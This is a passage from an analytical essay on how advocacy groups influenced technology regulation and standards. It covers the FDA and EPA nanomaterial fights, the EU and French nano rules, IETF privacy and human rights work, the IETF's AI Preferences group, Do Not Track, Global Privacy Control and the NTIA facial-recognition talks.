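The coalition had promised its own model of oversight, and in July 2007 a larger alliance of more than forty groups published a declaration of principles. It called for precaution, mandatory rules specific to nanotechnology, protection of the public, workers and the environment, transparency, public participation, attention to wider social effects, and liability for manufacturers. Krabbenborg notes that it asked governments either to amend existing laws or to create a new regulatory regime. The principles helped hold the alliance together, but they were too general for an official to turn into a rule.

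ICTA's petition to the FDA was much more specific. ICTA and seven other groups, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, filed it in May 2006, before the framework existed. They wanted the agency to define nanomaterials, test them as new substances and require labels on products containing them. They also asked it to treat sunscreens with nanoparticles as new drugs, which would need approval before sale, and to recall those already in shops.

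The FDA set up a task force and held a public meeting in October 2006, and its interim reply cited these steps as evidence of good faith. By October 2008 it had held a second meeting but had still not answered the substance of the petition, and ICTA dismissed the exercise as "more process for the sake of process". The petitioners sued in December 2011 to force an answer. In April 2012 the FDA rejected most of their requests and issued draft guidance for makers of food and cosmetics. The guidance was not binding, so after six years the petitioners had no label, no recall and no new category of drug. They had probably got the FDA to put its approach in writing a little sooner.

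The groups that refused had more success challenging EPA over nanoscale silver. Because this silver kills bacteria, US law treats it as a pesticide, and a manufacturer needs EPA's approval to sell it for that use. NRDC challenged two approvals, and in 2013 a federal appeals court set aside part of the first, for a silver coating for textiles, because EPA had not followed its own rule for deciding when a risk to toddlers was too high. In 2017 the same court struck down the second, for a silver product used in plastics and textiles, because EPA had not shown that selling it served the public interest. These are the clearest cases in which one of the twenty signatories changed what a company could lawfully sell.

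As in Rifkin's case over the frost bacteria, the court enforced a duty that Congress had already placed on the agency. The petition to the FDA asked officials to create new duties, a request they could refuse much more easily.

### Labels and a register in Europe

The EU's 2009 cosmetics regulation gave campaigners the label that the FDA had denied them. Since July 2013, manufacturers have had to put "nano" in brackets after the name of every nanoscale ingredient. They must also notify the European Commission six months before selling products with certain nanomaterials. The EU passed similar labelling rules for food in 2011 and for biocides, such as disinfectants, in 2012.

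The European Parliament added the label, which was not in the Commission's original proposal. Campaigners had helped to put the subject on Parliament's agenda. Friends of the Earth published a survey of nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics in 2006, and consumer organisations also pressed for labels. But the Royal Society had recommended naming nanoparticles in ingredient lists in 2004, and the EU's own scientific advisers on consumer products called for a fresh review of those in sunscreens in 2007, so Parliament might well have acted without the campaigners. None of this depended on the groups' refusal to work with DuPont. They had not tied themselves to a voluntary scheme, but neither had Environmental Defense, which did work with the company.

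Groups that took part in official talks did more to bring about France's compulsory register. In 2007 the government brought together environmental groups, trade unions, employers, local authorities and state officials for the "Grenelle de l'environnement", a national negotiation on environmental policy. Its conclusions included a commitment to mandatory declaration of nanoparticles and a national public debate on them. Parliament wrote the commitment into law in August 2009 and passed the detailed provisions in July 2010.

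Since 2013, any company that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a nanoparticle substance in France has had to declare the amount and its uses. The first declarations totalled about 500,000 tonnes. Environmental groups and unions helped to win this binding national rule by negotiating. They had two advantages that Environmental Defense lacked: the state took part in the talks, and it had said in advance that it would legislate.

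### The French debate of 2009 and 2010

The independent commission in charge of the promised public debate planned 17 meetings around France between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters disrupted several of them, led most visibly by Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, a collective from Grenoble, a centre of French nanotechnology research. They argued that taking part meant accepting the technology, because the state had already made its choice and wanted the debate to win people over.

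They had evidence for this. Minatec, a large research complex in Grenoble, had opened in 2006, and the government had announced a €70 million nanotechnology programme only months before the first meeting. Their complaint resembles Wehling's about invited participation, though he prefers critics who organise their own inquiry. The Grenoble meeting of 1 December collapsed amid shouting. The organisers then restricted entry, cancelled some of the remaining meetings and moved much of the discussion online.

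The protesters therefore deprived the debate of legitimacy, far more completely than Greenpeace and its allies had done in the Netherlands over GM food. They also made it harder for others, including the groups that had asked for the debate in 2007, to question officials face to face. Neither side's conduct had much effect on the law. Parliament had committed to the register two months before the debate opened, and it passed the detailed provisions five months after the debate closed. State funding for nanotechnology also continued.

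## Internet protocols: privacy and human rights advocates inside the IETF

Anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that writes the internet's protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. Its standards include HTTP, which carries web pages, and TLS, which encrypts them. Privacy and human rights advocates have worked inside the IETF for more than twenty years, so it is a good place to see what critics achieve when no formal rule keeps them out.

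### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no formal members and takes no votes. Its working groups argue on public mailing lists that anyone with an email address can join, and they meet in person three times a year. Many participants work for companies with a strong interest in the result, but *HTTP Cookies* (2001) notes that by custom they speak for themselves. An advocate therefore has the same formal standing as an engineer from Google, which was never the case at ISO or Codex.

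Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft. If a working group takes it up, the group's chairs decide when there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. At meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose area directors ask the whole IETF for comments and can send the text back. An approved document becomes a numbered Request for Comments (RFC), and its text never changes.

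Some RFCs are standards, while others only give advice or report research. Mark Nottingham, a long-time IETF participant, points out in *The Nature of Internet Standards* that no one requires companies to use most of the standards, so an RFC matters only if the people who write browsers and server software act on it.

### The wiretapping decision of 2000

Since 1994 American law has required telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. As calls began to move onto the internet, engineers asked in 1999 whether IETF protocols should include features for wiretapping. Participants debated this on a special mailing list and at a meeting in Washington that November, and most opposed it. In May 2000 the IESG and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small advisory group, recorded the decision against wiretapping features in RFC 2804. They reasoned that wiretapping laws vary between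 countries while a protocol has to work everywhere, and that the features would make protocols more complex and so less secure.

Civil-liberties groups had publicly urged the IETF to refuse, but engineers led the debate and gave engineering reasons for refusing. The decision applied only to IETF standards. The IAB and IESG wanted companies that built wiretapping features to describe them openly, and in 2004 the network equipment maker Cisco described its own in an RFC. Fred Baker, who co-wrote it, had chaired the IETF at the time of the refusal.

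### Privacy guidance from advocacy staff

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, started sending staff to the IETF in the early 2000s, where they stayed for years and wrote technical text. One of their early projects, Geopriv, was a format for sending a person's location over the internet. John Morris of CDT helped to write its requirements, under which the location would be sent with the person's rules for its use, such as how long the recipient could keep it. But when browser makers needed a way for websites to request a visitor's location, they rejected Geopriv as too complex. Browsers now ask users for permission to share their location but attach no conditions to it.

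CDT staff also led the work on privacy guidance for all protocol designers. In December 2010 the IAB helped hold a workshop on the subject. *Report from the Internet Privacy Workshop* (Cooper, 2012) acknowledged that participants were still far from understanding how to address privacy systematically. CDT's Alissa Cooper became the lead author of the guidance, which replaced an earlier draft under Morris's name. Her co-authors included a German data-protection official and engineers from Nokia Siemens Networks and Skype.

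The IAB published the result in July 2013 as RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013). It describes the main threats to privacy, suggests ways to reduce them and gives designers a checklist of questions. One threat is correlation, in which somebody combines pieces of information about a person from different places.

The guidance came out a month after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal the agency's mass surveillance. His disclosures had almost no influence on it, because Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2012) had circulated a draft with the same title and authors the previous October. The guidance is the clearest case of advocacy staff leading a piece of IETF work from start to finish.

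The guidance was weak because it let authors decide whether their document needed a privacy section. By contrast, the IETF had required a security section in every RFC since 1993. For years many authors wrote only a sentence or two, but the sections improved once the IETF had detailed guidance, volunteers who reviewed drafts, and area directors who held up documents that dealt with security badly. Nearly every RFC now mentions security, but by 2015 only about a fifth mentioned privacy, and the IETF had closed its team of volunteer privacy reviewers for lack of activity.

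### Engineers declare surveillance an attack

Many engineers took Snowden's disclosures personally. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had secretly weakened an encryption standard published by the US standards agency, abusing a process much like the IETF's. Martin Thomson, who writes IETF standards, submitted an Internet-Draft whose whole text was a six-line poem ending "never again".

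In November 2013 Russ Housley, the chair of the IAB, asked several hundred people at an IETF meeting to hum if they agreed that pervasive surveillance was an attack and that the IETF should take it into account in its standards. There was a loud hum in favour and silence when he asked for objections. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, made this position formal policy. Farrell was a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, and Tschofenig, an engineer at the chip designer ARM, was also one of Cooper's co-authors.

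Farrell and Tschofenig defined an attack as behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive does not matter, because governments, advertisers and criminals can use the same techniques. Protocol designers must be able to explain how they considered such attacks and justify their choices, but need not add a section on them. Farrell and Tschofenig left out legal and political questions, and conceded that the IETF does not control whether anybody deploys its protocols.

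Advocates had a small part in this. Nearly all of the 35 people named in the acknowledgments were engineers, although the list includes Cooper and Joseph Lorenzo Hall, CDT's chief technologist. The earlier privacy work had probably made the text easier to write, but it is hard to imagine several hundred engineers humming in support of it without Snowden's documents.

The policy affected later work. Polan, who attended an IETF meeting as a researcher, learned at a newcomers' orientation that the organisation now treated privacy as part of its job. The policy faced a harder test in 2017 and 2018, when some companies wanted a way to decrypt traffic inside their own data centres under TLS 1.3, the new version of the encryption protocol. Opponents, including a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union, cited the statements on wiretapping and monitoring, and the proposal failed for lack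 of consensus. The companies could still take their request to another committee, as a losing advocacy group might, and ETSI, a European standards body, then published a variant of the protocol that allowed such decryption.

### How the web came to be encrypted

A site that uses HTTPS sends its pages over TLS. New America's *Case Study #1* lists three benefits: eavesdroppers cannot read the page, nobody can alter it on the way, and the visitor knows the site is genuine. The technology dates from 1994, but *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* notes that organisations long had little incentive to use it. The Firefox browser loaded fewer than a third of pages over HTTPS at the end of 2013, about 40% at the end of 2015, half in early 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

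RFC 7258 alone can't explain much of the spread of web encryption, because the IETF didn't require encryption even in HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's main protocol that it finished in 2015. Browser makers announced that they would support HTTP/2 only with encryption, so in practice any site that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt.

Browser makers also put other pressure on sites, which CDT's *The time has come to move to HTTPS* explained to website owners. Google gave encrypted sites a small boost in its search results. Chrome and Firefox were about to start marking unencrypted pages as insecure, and some new features, such as video chat, worked only over HTTPS. In *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web*, Barnes, King and colleagues (2017) credit security engineers, researchers and browser makers with the long effort to spread HTTPS. Several of the paper's writers worked for Google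 or Mozilla, which makes Firefox, so they were partly describing their own work, but the incentives are a matter of record.

The browser makers had commercial as well as principled reasons for supporting encryption. It stops phone and cable companies from reading what their customers do online or inserting advertisements into pages, and some of those companies wanted to compete with Google for advertising. It does not stop the website, or Google's advertising code on the page, from recording the visit. An engineer told the anthropologist Corinne Cath in an interview that "connectivity is about money," and made a similar point about QUIC, a transport protocol from Google that improves connections for everyone and also benefits the company.

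Advocates contributed most by building Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues free certificates, which websites need to use HTTPS. Certificates used to cost money and expire unless somebody renewed them by hand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, began planning the service with Mozilla and the University of Michigan in 2012, before the Snowden disclosures, and they opened it to the public in December 2015. The protocol behind it became an IETF standard in 2019, and an EFF engineer was one of its authors.

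Big sites would very likely have moved to HTTPS without EFF, since browser makers were pushing them to switch and could wait until they did. Those sites also account for most page loads, so free certificates may explain only a modest part of the rise in Firefox's figures. But many small sites had no budget for certificates and nobody to look after them, and without a free alternative for those sites, browser makers probably could not have marked unencrypted pages as insecure so soon. Mozilla might have started a free service without EFF, but EFF was involved from the beginning and wrote much of the software that website owners used.

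### Human rights considerations

Advocates next tried to widen the subject from privacy to human rights in general. In October 2014 two of them proposed that the IETF's research arm study how protocols affect rights such as free expression. The core group was a lawyer who ran a Brazilian digital-rights organisation, a technologist from ARTICLE 19, a London free-expression group, and an American engineer who was a longtime IETF participant. By 2017 about 75 people had taken part, roughly a third each from companies, advocacy groups and universities. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017), published as RFC 8280, reports the results and gives guidelines that engineers could apply to a new protocol.

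In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath found only a handful of RFCs with a human rights section. In one of these, a 2019 RFC on passwords, the section described the right to keep and bear arms as an example of the most fundamental human right, and recommended the protocol as a weapon against attackers, including governments and lawyers. The advocates had hoped instead that engineers would think harder about censorship.

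Cath's evidence comes from 65 interviews and years of observing the IETF. She co-wrote RFC 8280, so she had reason to look for signs of its success, which makes her account of its failure more believable. She thinks the main obstacle was engineers' shared belief that they should not prescribe how people use their protocols. The engineers regarded standards as voluntary advice that helps independent networks work together. Some told her that protocols connect machines, so human rights had nothing to do with them. Others feared that addressing rights would bring in governments and make the IETF resemble a UN agency.

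This explanation is incomplete, because three years before RFC 8280 the same engineers had accepted RFC 7258, which told them to consider surveillance in every design. RFC 7258 treated surveillance as an attack, which was already a familiar engineering problem, and Snowden had supplied the evidence that it was happening. Cath also observes that advocates struggled whenever engineers could not measure or test a concern in the network. It is much harder to test whether a protocol respects freedom of assembly than whether it exposes a user's address.

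Other scholars put more of the blame on the advocates. Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei, whom Cath discusses, called the effort futile because it exaggerated how far protocols determine what happens in society. A government that wants to censor can usually do so whatever the protocol allows. Cath does not consider the cultural barriers insurmountable. A count of human rights sections may also miss some influence, since an engineer could change a design after talking with an advocate and never mention it, though no one has shown that this happened often.

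*Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) revised the advice as RFC 9620. It remains a research document that area directors don't have to enforce and protocol authors don't have to respond to.

### Cost and culture

Taking part costs money even where anyone may join. CDT (2023) told the UN's human rights office that civil society organisations are a small minority in technical standards bodies, mainly because they have fewer resources than companies. At a UN forum that year, the academic Colin Perkins named funding as the main barrier, according to Digital Watch's *Internet standards and human rights* (2023), a machine-written account of the session. Another speaker said it takes about three years to get from a first draft to an RFC, which is roughly as long as an ISO standard takes. People can follow the work remotely, but Perkins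 thought this was less effective than attending in person.

Funding doesn't shield advocates from the IETF's style of argument. Participants pride themselves on being blunt, and Cath (2026) argues in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* that this and similar habits put women and people without a company behind them at a disadvantage. Cath is now interim digital director at ARTICLE 19, so she speaks partly as an advocate, but there is public evidence for her complaint. In 2020 Mallory Knodel, an advocate, and others proposed that RFCs stop using terms such as "master" and "slave" for pairs of devices. The argument on the main mailing list became so heated, and participants broke the code of conduct so often, that the IETF's chair muted the discussion.

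Alissa Cooper, formerly of CDT, became chair in 2017, several years after joining Cisco. Her career is probably the best argument for the patient approach, though she was a company engineer when she became chair. Nick Doty studied privacy work at the IETF and the web's standards body, the W3C, and took part in some of it. In *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020), he similarly concluded that the key was integrating values into engineering and bringing together different kinds of expertise. On this account, a group that can send one specialist for ten years will probably do better than one that sends ten campaigners for a year, but it also risks losing that specialist to a company that pays more.

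Advocacy groups have kept participating despite all this. Knodel, Salazar and Ansari (2023) wrote *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)* for newcomers on behalf of CDT and ARTICLE 19. None of these groups has staged a public walkout over privacy or human rights, perhaps because the IETF does not depend on their presence. It has no seats reserved for civil society, so their absence would not be conspicuous.

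### Preferences about AI

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to give website owners a standard way to state how AI companies may use their content. Website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from certain pages. The group is working on a vocabulary of preferences, such as not allowing a page to be used in AI training, and a method of attaching them to pages.

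An advocacy organisation has a better position here than CDT had in most of its projects. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, edits the vocabulary with Martin Thomson of Mozilla, who wrote the 2013 poem. Thomson edits the other document with Gary Illyes of Google. Staff from the BBC and from Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, took part in meetings in 2026.

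Editors record what the working group agrees on, and it has agreed on very little. At a meeting in London in July 2025, participants could not reconcile two positions on how finished AI systems use content, as opposed to how companies train them, and the editors kept a broad category for AI use in the draft. Open Future (2025) still had the impression at the end of the meeting that the group was close to consensus, although the group had rushed the discussion of that question. When the chairs later asked for final approval, the group could not reach consensus. In September 2025 the IETF moved the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026.

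Nottingham, who chairs the group with Suresh Krishnan, told participants in March 2026 that they had removed many of the contentious terms, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. He also complained that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. Keller and Thomson (2026) opened their April draft with a warning in capital letters that it did not reflect consensus. By the end of July, the draft on attaching preferences to pages had expired, and the vocabulary was still a working document.

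Companies and publishers care about the wording because the signals may acquire some legal force, at least in Europe. The IETF cannot make crawlers obey them, but AI companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models promise to follow robots.txt as the IETF defines it, and later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. The group's definition of "training" could therefore determine what signatories may copy.

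The people who use AI tools have had less attention. An individual draft submitted in November 2025 discusses how the signals would affect them, but the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists it as a related document, not as the working group's own. Organizations that want AI companies to ask permission before they train on anything have a larger problem, because the working group's charter is about expressing preferences. These signals leave it to each website's owner to object, and an owner who sends no signal has not refused.

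## Do Not Track and facial recognition: two sets of privacy talks that advocates left

A browser setting called Do Not Track was a forerunner of the signals that the IETF is writing for AI companies. Browsers began to offer it in 2011 so that users could tell websites they did not want companies to follow them around the web. Privacy advocates then spent years at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards for web pages and browsers, arguing with advertisers over what a site had to do when it received the signal. From 2014 some of the same people negotiated with companies over facial recognition, in talks run by a US government agency. One prominent advocate quit the W3C group, and nine organisations together quit the facial recognition talks. A few states passed laws on both subjects, so the results of leaving can be compared with those of legislation.

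### A signal without an agreed meaning

When a browser opens a news page, it usually also fetches advertisements and invisible code from many other companies. Each company can store a cookie, a small identifying file, in the browser and use it to recognise that browser on any other site that carries the company's code. Over several months, an advertising company can build a detailed record of what one person reads.

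Do Not Track let a user object to tracking once, for every site. The browser adds a line to each request it sends, with the value 1 if the user prefers not to be tracked and 0 if the user allows it. The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, which Fielding and Singer (2019) edited for Adobe and Apple, puts no duty on the site that receives the line. It leaves others to write rules that a site could promise to follow. The line was easy to add. Microsoft put it into Internet Explorer in March 2011 and Apple put it into Safari a month later, according to LWN, a news site for programmers. Google did not add it to Chrome until November 2012.

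The W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 to agree on a Do Not Track standard. Advocates had prominent roles in it. CDT staff and people from Google were among the editors of *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the document on what sites should do. Lee Tien of EFF started a side group for consumer and privacy organisations that could not keep up with the calls and meetings.

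The members never agreed on what a site should stop doing when it received the signal. Advocates wanted sites to stop most collection of people's browsing across different sites. Advertisers would give up some uses of the data but wanted to keep collecting it. The two sides also disagreed about who could switch the signal on. In 2012 Microsoft announced that the next Internet Explorer would send it unless the user turned it off, and advertising companies replied that they would ignore signals nobody had chosen to send. The advertisers won this point. Under Fielding and Singer's version of the text, browser makers are to leave the signal off until the user deliberately chooses to send it, which in practice meant that most people never would.

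### July to September 2013

The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade associations, proposed its own version of the rules in the summer of 2013. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), a site that received the signal would stop keeping the exact addresses of the pages a person visited but could still record presumed interests, such as travel. Anyone who wanted no targeted advertising would have to use the industry's existing cookie-based opt-out. The DAA argued, probably correctly, that companies were more likely to adopt this version than any other.

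Mozilla and Apple joined the privacy advocates in objecting. They measured the proposal against criteria that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had published in 2012, including that a user's choice should persist and should cover data collection as well as advertisements. On 16 July the group's chairs, the law professor Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter of Intel, rejected the proposal as "less protective of privacy and user choice than their earlier initiatives" and kept a June draft as the working text. Chairs at the W3C judge whether a group has consensus and can settle a dispute by choosing the option that drew the weakest objections.

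The advocates had therefore won the most important decision so far. Two weeks later Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and one of the most vocal advocates, resigned. In *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), he counted 10 meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails in just over two years, with at least 23 disputed issues still open. The deadline had slipped from January 2012 to July 2013, and the chairs had just dropped the July deadline without asking the group. He also doubted that the June draft had a future, because both camps disliked it. Advertising groups and Yahoo thought companies could not or would not adopt it, while two advocacy groups, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Digital Democracy, wanted it much stronger.

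A member who stayed answered within hours. He thought the chairs' ruling was the biggest step in two years towards resolving the main issues, so this was the wrong time to leave. Tien took a position between them, urging the group to decide openly whether to continue. He wrote that there was "no shame" in recognising, after long and honest efforts, that consensus was impossible. Mayer told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that with so many vested interests it was difficult "for one grad student to make a difference". He had already written code that would make Firefox block most third-party cookies, and he turned to a Stanford project that was drawing up lists of which cookies browsers should accept.

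On 17 September the DAA left too. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that the group had still not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and that the W3C was built to settle technical questions rather than public policy. He quoted Mayer's resignation letter twice, including the line "this is the absence of process", to argue that people on all sides had given up. Mayer had objected to the procedure partly because it was failing to protect users, but the DAA used his objection to justify leaving without admitting that it had lost on substance.

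Swire, who had stepped down earlier that month, replied the same day in a thread preserved by the W3C's chief executive, Jaffe (2013). He wrote that he had met the leaders of every DAA member, that the group had spent more of its calls on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change, and that the chairs had explained their ruling in about 40 pages. Consumer advocates had complained that the DAA was getting too much time. But Swire admitted that he no longer saw how to reach a standard that both sides would actively support. Two of the largest advertising trade associations, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Direct Marketing Association, wrote that they were staying. The industry thus withdrew its endorsement but stayed in the group, much as critics of the 2025 Asilomar meeting signed a protest while one of them attended.

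The advocates who stayed were not optimistic either. The Center for Digital Democracy planned to remain as long as it could improve the result, but it doubted that the W3C could produce a good one and called on the United States and the EU to legislate. Consumer Watchdog reported that in a poll of members that autumn, 26 respondents, a majority, voted against continuing under the leadership's plan, and 17 preferred to stop altogether. The W3C continued anyway, with Justin Brookman of CDT as a new co-chair.

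### How many sites complied

The group lasted another five years and brought both documents to the stage at which the W3C invites companies to implement a finished text, but very few did. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, according to the announcement (Jia 2019), adoption had not proceeded. Fielding and Singer added that neither browser makers nor advertising companies had shown any sign of planning to support the text. Members argued over how to word this. In an email thread from Seltzer, the W3C's strategy lead, one draft blamed W3C members for being unwilling to implement the standard, and a reply blamed websites.

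Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the sites that honoured the Do Not Track signal, but few are known to have done so. Twitter and Pinterest promised to respect it, but without an agreed standard each set its own rules, and Twitter dropped its promise in 2017. From 2014 a California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and many complied by stating that they did not respond to it.

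So it made little difference that Mayer left or that Brookman stayed. The advocates who remained kept the advertisers' weaker text from becoming the standard, but the text they defended reduced tracking no more than the DAA's would have, and possibly less, since some companies might have adopted the DAA's. Browser makers did more for users. Apple began restricting tracking cookies in Safari in 2017, and Mozilla began blocking known ones by default in Firefox in 2019. Mozilla had never made Mayer's code the default, but he was right that browser makers had the leverage, because a browser can block a cookie without the advertiser's agreement.

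### Global Privacy Control, with a law behind it

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave Californians the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. The law came out of a ballot campaign rather than a standards body. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure to the state's voters, and withdrew it when the legislature passed the act instead. The state's attorney general then wrote regulations that required businesses to accept a signal from a browser as a valid request not to sell a user's information.

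In April 2020 a coalition brought the W3C a new signal designed for this right, Global Privacy Control (GPC). PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, lists EFF, Mozilla, Consumer Reports and two newspapers among its backers, along with Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University. Brookman, who had moved to Consumer Reports, became one of the editors. GPC is much simpler than Do Not Track. The browser sends the value 1 or sends nothing. There is no value for consent and no companion document on what sites should do, because the law already sets that out. The group also did not have to define "tracking", since it could take the words "sell" and "share" from California's statute.

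Companies that ignored the signal began to pay settlements. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora settled with California for $1.2 million. The health site Healthline paid $1.55 million in 2025. Investigators had found that it still set 118 advertising cookies after a visitor opted out by three methods, including GPC. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026 over failures in its opt-outs. About a dozen states now require businesses to respect such signals, although published counts range from eight to twelve. Regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut investigate together.

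GPC has won far more support from websites than Do Not Track did. By August 2026 more than 385,000 websites had declared support for it, according to the W3C's record of a design review, *WG New Spec* (2026). The record also includes Amazon's disclosure that in 2025 it received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of advertising based on activity elsewhere, most of them from visitors with GPC switched on.

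But declared support doesn't guarantee compliance. In an audit run from a Californian address in March 2026, 55% of 7,634 popular sites set advertising cookies despite the signal, PPC Land reports. Setting a cookie doesn't prove that a company sold anyone's data, so the share breaking the law may be smaller. The signal also doesn't affect what a company does with data it collects on its own sites, so the largest platforms lose less from it than smaller advertising firms do.

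The W3C's privacy group adopted GPC as official work in November 2024, but it was still a working draft in the summer of 2026. That October the W3C's technical reviewers were satisfied but had concerns, mainly because the text follows American law so closely that other countries may find it hard to use. One reviewer had asked how GPC differed from Do Not Track, and another answered that GPC was backed by a law. Europeans have no such law yet. The European Commission proposed making signals of this kind binding, but the EU's member governments dropped the clause from their version in June 2026.

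Chrome, Safari and Edge, the browsers most people use, did not offer GPC voluntarily, so California's legislature passed the Opt Me Out Act. The law, signed in October 2025 after the governor vetoed a similar bill the year before, requires every browser on a computer or phone to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state agency that enforces the privacy act. It also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal.

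The Markup (2025), in *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, expected people in other states to benefit from the law, since companies might not build a separate browser for California. That may be too hopeful, because Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported in August that Google would probably show the setting only where local law requires it. On 4 December CalPrivacy (2026) opened a rulemaking that would name GPC and make businesses obey opt-out signals before they deploy tracking technologies used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

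The law mattered most here, but the advocates who had learned from Do Not Track had a signal ready when the law needed one. The Californian regulators could have accepted another signal, or Do Not Track itself. They would probably have had more trouble enforcing Do Not Track, because its users had asked not to be tracked and the statute does not mention tracking.

### Facial recognition and the one premise

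In 2012 the Obama White House published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights", a set of broad principles without the force of law. It asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, to bring companies and advocates together to write codes of conduct that applied the principles. Signing a code would be voluntary, but the FTC could act against a company that signed one and then broke it.

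NTIA opened its talks on facial recognition in February 2014. The software measures a face, turns the measurements into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Facebook was already using it to suggest names for people in users' photographs. NTIA limited the talks to commercial uses. According to Next TV, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Digital Democracy objected at the second meeting, arguing that companies share their data with governments and that commercial and government uses could not be separated. Both groups stayed in the talks. That May the ACLU submitted a set of ethical rules, and in August the biometrics industry's trade association responded with its own recommendations.

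The talks paused after eleven months of meetings and resumed on 11 June 2015 with consent on the agenda. The advocates proposed that companies should generally get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them, and the trade associations refused. The advocates then tried the easiest case they could think of, proposing that a company should ask before identifying by name someone who is walking down a public street and has never heard of the company. In the joint statement published by EFF, they reported that they could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise".

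Within days, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout the sixteen months withdrew. They came from the ACLU, EFF, CDT, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Watchdog, Consumer Action, Common Sense Media, the Center for Digital Democracy and a privacy centre at Georgetown University. Brookman signed for CDT, although he had stayed in the Do Not Track group when Mayer left. He probably stayed in 2013 because the chairs had just ruled in the advocates' favour and there was a draft to defend, whereas the NTIA talks had no chair with the power to rule and no text the advocates wanted.

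The people who left explained the deadlock in two ways. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation wrote in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might restrict their business. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown attributed the deadlock to trade associations doing most of the talking. He argued that a company that abuses its customers' photographs may lose those customers, while an association has no customers and exists to prevent regulation. The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can't save you from corporate eyes* (2015) summarises his argument and adds that, by his account, representatives of Facebook and Microsoft also rejected the proposal. Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates pull out of U.S. facial recognition discussions* notes that Microsoft had publicly supported asking consumers first. Both reports could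 be accurate, since a company may be willing to ask for consent voluntarily and still oppose a rule that requires it.

The associations were defending rules looser than the laws of Illinois and Texas, which already banned companies from using facial recognition to identify people without their informed consent. According to The Intercept (2015), this meant one American in eight had a legal right to what the advocates were asking for.

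### A code without consumers

NTIA replied that the process worked best when everybody took part, and that it would continue. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called the next meeting, in July 2015, extremely productive. But NTIA's record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, lists only two more meetings, in March and June 2016. At the June meeting, the remaining participants agreed on a document of about three pages.

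NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* asks little of companies. They "are encouraged" to publish a policy on the face templates they collect, post notices where they use the technology, and consider several factors before they start, including whether people enrol voluntarily or involuntarily. Consent is never a condition. The recommendations do not apply to the prevention of shoplifting or fraud, to police and military uses, or to software that only estimates the age or sex of passers-by.

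Trade associations praised the code, but the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Digital Democracy said in *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that it did not deserve to be called best practice and that it justified their decision to withdraw. They pointed out that the code did not require companies to let people see or delete their facial templates, and only encouraged companies that offered this option to mention it. Roberts (2016), in *Tech Industry's Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, reports that Michelle De Mooy of CDT called the document "toothless" and complained that nobody had tried to bring the consumer groups back.

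A neutral comparison supports these critics, who had a stake in the code looking bad. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the voluntary guidelines that various organisations had proposed. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, found that most called for consent before a company identified a stranger from an image. The code, which took sixteen months of negotiation and another year of drafting, was weaker than most of the guidelines already proposed.

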